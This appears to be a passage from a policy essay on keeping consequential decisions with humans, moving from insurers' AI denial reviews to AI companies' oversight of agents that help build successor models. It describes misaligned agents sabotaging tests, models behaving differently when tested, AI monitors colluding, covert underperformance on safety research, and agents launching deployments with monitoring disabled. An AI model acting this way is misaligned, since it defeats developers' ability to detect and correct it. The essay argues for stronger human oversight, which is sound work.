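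Planted errors test whether the doctor is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, rotate to other work or retrain. Airport security does the same with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If there is one genuine mistake per thousand denials, the insurer would need about 50,000 reviews to see how a doctor responds to 50 mistakes. By planting 50, it can find out in a few weeks. A doctor who caught 45 of them would have a catch rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%.

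Planting errors also makes mistakes more common, which should make doctors more alert to them. But doctors will probably overturn more sound denials too, because people who expect to find something tend to report it more readily. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, which are likely to be subtler than anything an auditor would invent. The insurer must then remove the planted errors before a letter reaches a patient.

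Caseload limits address the cause that Aghion and Tirole identified, which is that an overloaded boss endorses what she has no time to examine. A doctor who spends five minutes on each denial can decide 96 in eight hours, so an insurer that assigns 300 has chosen to have denials signed without proper review. A minimum time per case is easier to impose but also easy to evade, because a doctor can open a file and wait. Mitchell and colleagues instead suggest monitoring whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer on complex cases. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people tend to satisfy any measure that becomes a target. The evidence that caseload limits improve decisions is mostly indirect, from studies of fatigue and overload.

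Courts' preferred remedy is to require written reasons, and Justice Sheehan in Quebec believed that writing them exposes bad first impressions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed decades of experiments on accountability and found that it encourages careful thought mainly when people know before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. A doctor who writes reasons after reading the agent's draft, for managers who would prefer a denial, meets neither condition.

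The reasons people give are also poor evidence that they decided independently. Most participants in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study could justify their choices, often in the agent's words. An auditor would learn more by comparing the doctor's reasons with the agent's draft, or by asking the doctor for a fact from the records that the draft left out. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers also recommend changing the agent so that it gives the strongest case for each option or asks for the user's view first. Under the first approach, an insurer's agent would write the strongest argument for covering each scan it proposes to deny.

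### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here directly compares a reservation rule with a threshold rule. The closest is an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The researchers used the results to calculate how best to divide the work. Because radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, it was usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. This calculation favors deferral on grounds of accuracy, but the experiment didn't test a rule that reserves one kind of outcome.

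The insurer could run the trial that is missing. It would randomly assign requests to three groups and let the agent approve requests alone in all of them, under the same confidence threshold. The groups would differ only in how they treat the requests that the agent would deny:

| Group | Agent at least 97% confident in denial | Agent less confident | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Agent denies | Doctor decides | Records only |
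| Reservation, with draft | Doctor decides | Doctor decides | Records and the agent's draft denial |
| Reservation, without draft | Doctor decides | Doctor decides | Records only, mixed with requests the agent would approve |

Comparing the first and third groups would show what reserving the decision achieves, and comparing the second and third would show how the draft changes that. A panel of doctors who didn't know the group or the outcome would determine the right answer for a random sample of cases, including approvals. The insurer would count wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately, and would also record delays, appeals, doctors' hours and what later happened to the patients.

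The size of the trial depends on how rare the mistakes are. The trial needs about 2,300 denials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful denial rates of 2% and 1%, and about 23,500 in each group if the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%. A large insurer could reach either number, though paying a panel to examine 70,000 denials would be expensive.

Patients in the threshold group would also need protection from the agent's mistakes. The insurer could have a separate doctor check each of the agent's denials before it took effect, and record what the agent would have done. Adding this check in the other two groups would change what the insurer wanted to measure, because a doctor who knows that someone else will check the file has less reason to read it.

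A fourth group could test whether patients want a human to decide. Jabarian and Henkel let some applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, and 78% chose the AI. The insurer could tell these patients how often its doctors and its agent are wrong and how long each takes, then let them choose who decides.

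## Decisions about AI systems themselves

Suppose doctors recheck one in 20 of the denials that an insurer's AI agent issues alone, and the agent proposes, with 99.9% confidence, that one in 100 would be enough. The insurer can trust the agent's confidence in its denials if past checks have shown that confidence to be accurate. No such record supports its confidence in this proposal, and if the proposal is wrong, fewer checks will make the mistake harder to find.

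AI companies face a larger version of this problem because agents now do much of the research that produces new models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) says that people still set research priorities and judge results, but that each generation of AI systems has more influence on the next as AI does more of the work.

### Judging one's own cause

English law bars judges from deciding cases in which they have a financial stake, even if they would decide correctly. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's decree in favor of a canal company because he owned shares in the company, although nobody thought the shares had influenced him.

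An AI agent may be misaligned, meaning that training has given it aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned agent that helps build its successor could pass those aims on and sabotage the tests that would reveal them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

An agent's confidence can't rule out misalignment. A misaligned agent could lie about its confidence, or it could be sincerely confident that a decision is right by a standard its developers would reject. A good record is weak evidence too, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, acknowledges that AI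 systems inside AI companies may have the opportunity to manipulate both their successors' training and "the evidence used to assess their safety".

The earlier test of reasons for reserving decisions for humans assumed that everyone knew the system was accurate. For decisions about AI systems themselves, that assumption is in dispute. The argument for reserving these decisions is still about error, so it would lose its force if people could verify an agent's aims by a method the agent couldn't influence. Until then, more good results from the agent barely weaken the argument.

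Mistakes about successors can also accumulate in a way that wrongful denials don't. Suppose each sound model has a 1% chance of approving a successor with harmful aims, and a model with harmful aims always approves successors that share them. After ten generations, the chance that the current model has harmful aims is nearly 10%. If an outside check caught nine in ten such successors every time, and the company replaced them with sound ones, the chance would stay near 0.1%. (These numbers are invented, and the second assumes that the check's misses are independent. A flaw that escapes it once might escape it every time.)

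The argument also applies to people. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering. An executive who owns shares and approves a profitable release resembles the Lord Chancellor more than any agent does. So the argument supports having an independent decision-maker, and it supports having a human one only to the extent that people are the best available source of independence.

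### Letting another AI system decide

If the reviewer mainly needs to be independent, a different AI system might qualify. A company could use another developer's model that had no part in building the system under review and that people had tested separately. This would remove the objection that the agent is judging its own case.

Using a second AI system to monitor the first would still leave the problem of error. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them. Somebody also has to approve the second system, and if a third AI system does that, somebody has to approve the third. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. Its recommendations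 are based on a workshop of 20 experts from several countries.

The reply is more convincing if the second system can only object, because a false objection delays a release, while a false approval may be impossible to undo. A company could therefore require approval from a person and no objection from an independent AI system. This helps most if the person and the system make different mistakes.

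An independent system also can't settle how much risk to the public is worth taking for an earlier release. Like the insurer's choice of threshold, that depends on priorities and has no correct answer to check against. This remains a reason to leave the decision to humans even if someone finds a way to verify AI systems' aims.

### What Apollo Research wants companies to disclose

In 2024, scientists from several countries proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Apollo Research's November 2026 report makes the proposal more specific by suggesting which decisions a government list might include:

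- approving a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- approving, delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

Pistillo and colleagues also give shutting down agents or training runs as an example. They want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they ensure that those people form their own judgment, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. To show that its staff judge independently, a company could plant flawed proposals and report how many they reject.

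Apollo starts with the list of reserved decisions because companies have not made clear which ones will stay with people however capable AI becomes. On this point it cites *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper from the research organization RAND. By Apollo's account, RAND also treats an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. Apollo has an interest in the subject. It tests AI monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI and, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is one of four organizations assessing OpenAI from the inside.

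The third disclosure would probably not be empty. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled, which is close to the "weakening oversight" entry.

It makes more sense to let simple, separate software stop an AI run and to reserve the decision to restart it for humans. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's training work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and its research jobs have a mechanism that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Requiring human approval for such stops would make them slower and less safe.

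### How much people still do

Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means agents completed most of a task from a general request, while people supervised, corrected and approved the output. In over 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborated", doing large parts under close direction. Anthropic made these measurements itself, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI, and said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

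Pistillo and colleagues report that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. This fits OpenAI, whose reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to people for review. Pistillo and colleagues' calculation for Anthropic gives a much lower rate. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of about 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of these, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. That rate is at least 100 times lower than 0.01%, and it covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

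Neither rate shows who makes the major decisions. People could read one transcript in a million and still decide on every release, but they would rely on AI systems to choose and summarize nearly everything they knew about the agents' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that oversight becomes empty when human understanding falls below a certain level. A person who can't follow the research can still sign the approval. In the experiment described earlier, even experts who understood their task adopted their agent's view 86% of the time.

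### What the companies have committed to

People at the leading companies currently make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Assigning the decisions to people does not amount to promising never to delegate them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

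OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It describes full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in industries such as aviation, as an aspiration. Requiring evidence is valuable, but it does not by itself determine who must evaluate that evidence.

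In its original policy, Anthropic made a firmer commitment, which was to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans include keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to analyze them. In its November filing for the share offering, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but Pistillo and colleagues note that it has not said which.

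Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, which Clymer and colleagues quote, lists the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress as a risk. The company also has alert thresholds for machine learning research, and FutureSearch, a forecasting site, judged in October 2026 that it remained well short of them. A company uses such thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards, so they are closer to a warning system than to a list of decisions reserved for humans.

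### How competition shortens the list

Suppose a company takes 100 days to produce a new model. People spend 10 of those days on decisions, and agents can speed up the work that fills the other 90.

| Speed of the other work | Total time | Share spent on human decisions | Speedup from removing those decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 days | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 days | 53% | 2.1 times |
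| 100 times faster | 10.9 days | 92% | 12 times |

The human decisions take ten days in every row, but removing them becomes far more tempting as everything else gets faster. This pattern is known as Amdahl's law. Pistillo and colleagues argue that it will push companies to hand over one human step after another, since each remaining step becomes the bottleneck. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing that wait would make the sessions about five times faster.

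A company under this pressure can weaken human review without changing the wording of its list. It can raise the size at which a training run counts as "large", approve twenty runs at once, or give the approver an hour instead of a week.

The calculation overstates the pressure on the biggest decisions, because agents can't speed up everything else. If a training run needs 60 days of computing time however fast the agents work, a two-day human review adds only about 3% to the total time. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also disagreed about whether automated research would accelerate progress or reach a plateau. With less acceleration, waiting for human decisions would delay less progress.

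Human approval can also delay work that makes AI safer. This is a good objection to having people approve every experiment, since agents may run thousands and most are small and reversible. It is a weaker objection to reserving a short list of major decisions for people. Delegating those decisions would speed up safety research only if the agents did the research honestly, and Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on covert underperformance in safety research tasks.

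A company can evidently pause development while its rivals continue, at least for a while and after a serious warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. Its reasons were a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

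Anthropic says it weakened its commitment because if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. If that is right, a voluntary list will last only as long as every major competitor keeps a similar one. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of AI companies in July asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on every company it covered, but not on companies in countries that refused to join.

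### Borrowing rules from administrative law

Legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Nicholas Caputo suggests applying the same methods to AI systems that help govern AI. People would delegate for specific, limited purposes under clear principles, and would reserve some areas for themselves.

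Caputo adds procedural requirements for decisions that people can't easily judge on their merits. US courts can check whether an agency gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence, even when they can't tell whether it reached the best answer. AI systems would likewise have to explain their decisions and respond to public comments. Researchers could compare the explanations with the systems' written reasoning and internal workings, which nobody can do with a human official.

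Caputo would hand over more than the Apollo report's list suggests:

- An AI system could work out the technical details of when a model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the proposed threshold.
- An AI system could decide how to divide limited resources for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It would have to explain its choices, and people would approve very large shifts.
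- People, or AI systems under close human direction, might have to design thresholds for critical risks and rules for autonomous weapons.

Red-teaming is the most doubtful of these. An AI system that divides the testing resources also decides where testers don't look. If it is related to the model under test, it could steer testers away from a weakness through many small changes, none large enough to need approval. Caputo's proposal is safer if the system has no connection to that model and people assign some of the tests at random.

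The comparison with agencies is also weak when an AI agent writes both the decision and the record. Courts are independent of the agencies they review, and other people can often testify about what an agency did. If the only evidence is a record the AI agent wrote, good procedure may prove only that the agent can produce a convincing file. Caputo presents the analysis as preliminary. Its procedural rules would work best for systems whose records come from software they can't alter.

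### Who may change the list

Every list of decisions reserved for humans needs a rule for changing it, and changing the list should itself be a reserved decision. Otherwise, an agent could remove "weakening oversight" from the list and then weaken oversight without violating it. An agent could reasonably propose a change, but it should not prepare the only evidence for it.

Companies now largely amend their own policies. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside control. In April, for example, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel are among those who can propose updates to the company's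 governance framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

Frequent revision helps technical safeguards keep up with the models, but it suits a reservation list poorly because the company can withdraw an entry just when keeping it becomes expensive. A better rule would let the company add entries at once but require someone without a financial interest to approve any removal, after public notice and published reasons. A regulator could approve removals, as could a trust with enough independence and access. A competitor's decision to automate a step would not count as evidence for removal, since it shows only that keeping a human in that step is expensive.

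The person approving a removal would also need better evidence than outsiders usually get. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had been improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated that AI's growing role in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped from the study midway.

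Some decisions, such as scaling up an experiment, are reserved for humans because an agent might get them wrong. The evidence for removing one of these from the reserved list should include the agent's performance on deliberately planted flaws, a comparison with people on the same cases, and a full record of the times it exceeded its authority. Outsiders should collect this evidence in ways the agent can't influence. No such evidence could justify removing a decision that is reserved because it depends on priorities, such as how much danger to the public is acceptable.

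The entry on oversight should be the last of the error-based entries to be removed. A company that wrongly lets agents choose their own experiments may still discover the mistake through its monitors, but wrongly letting agents weaken those monitors may leave it unable to discover that mistake or any other.
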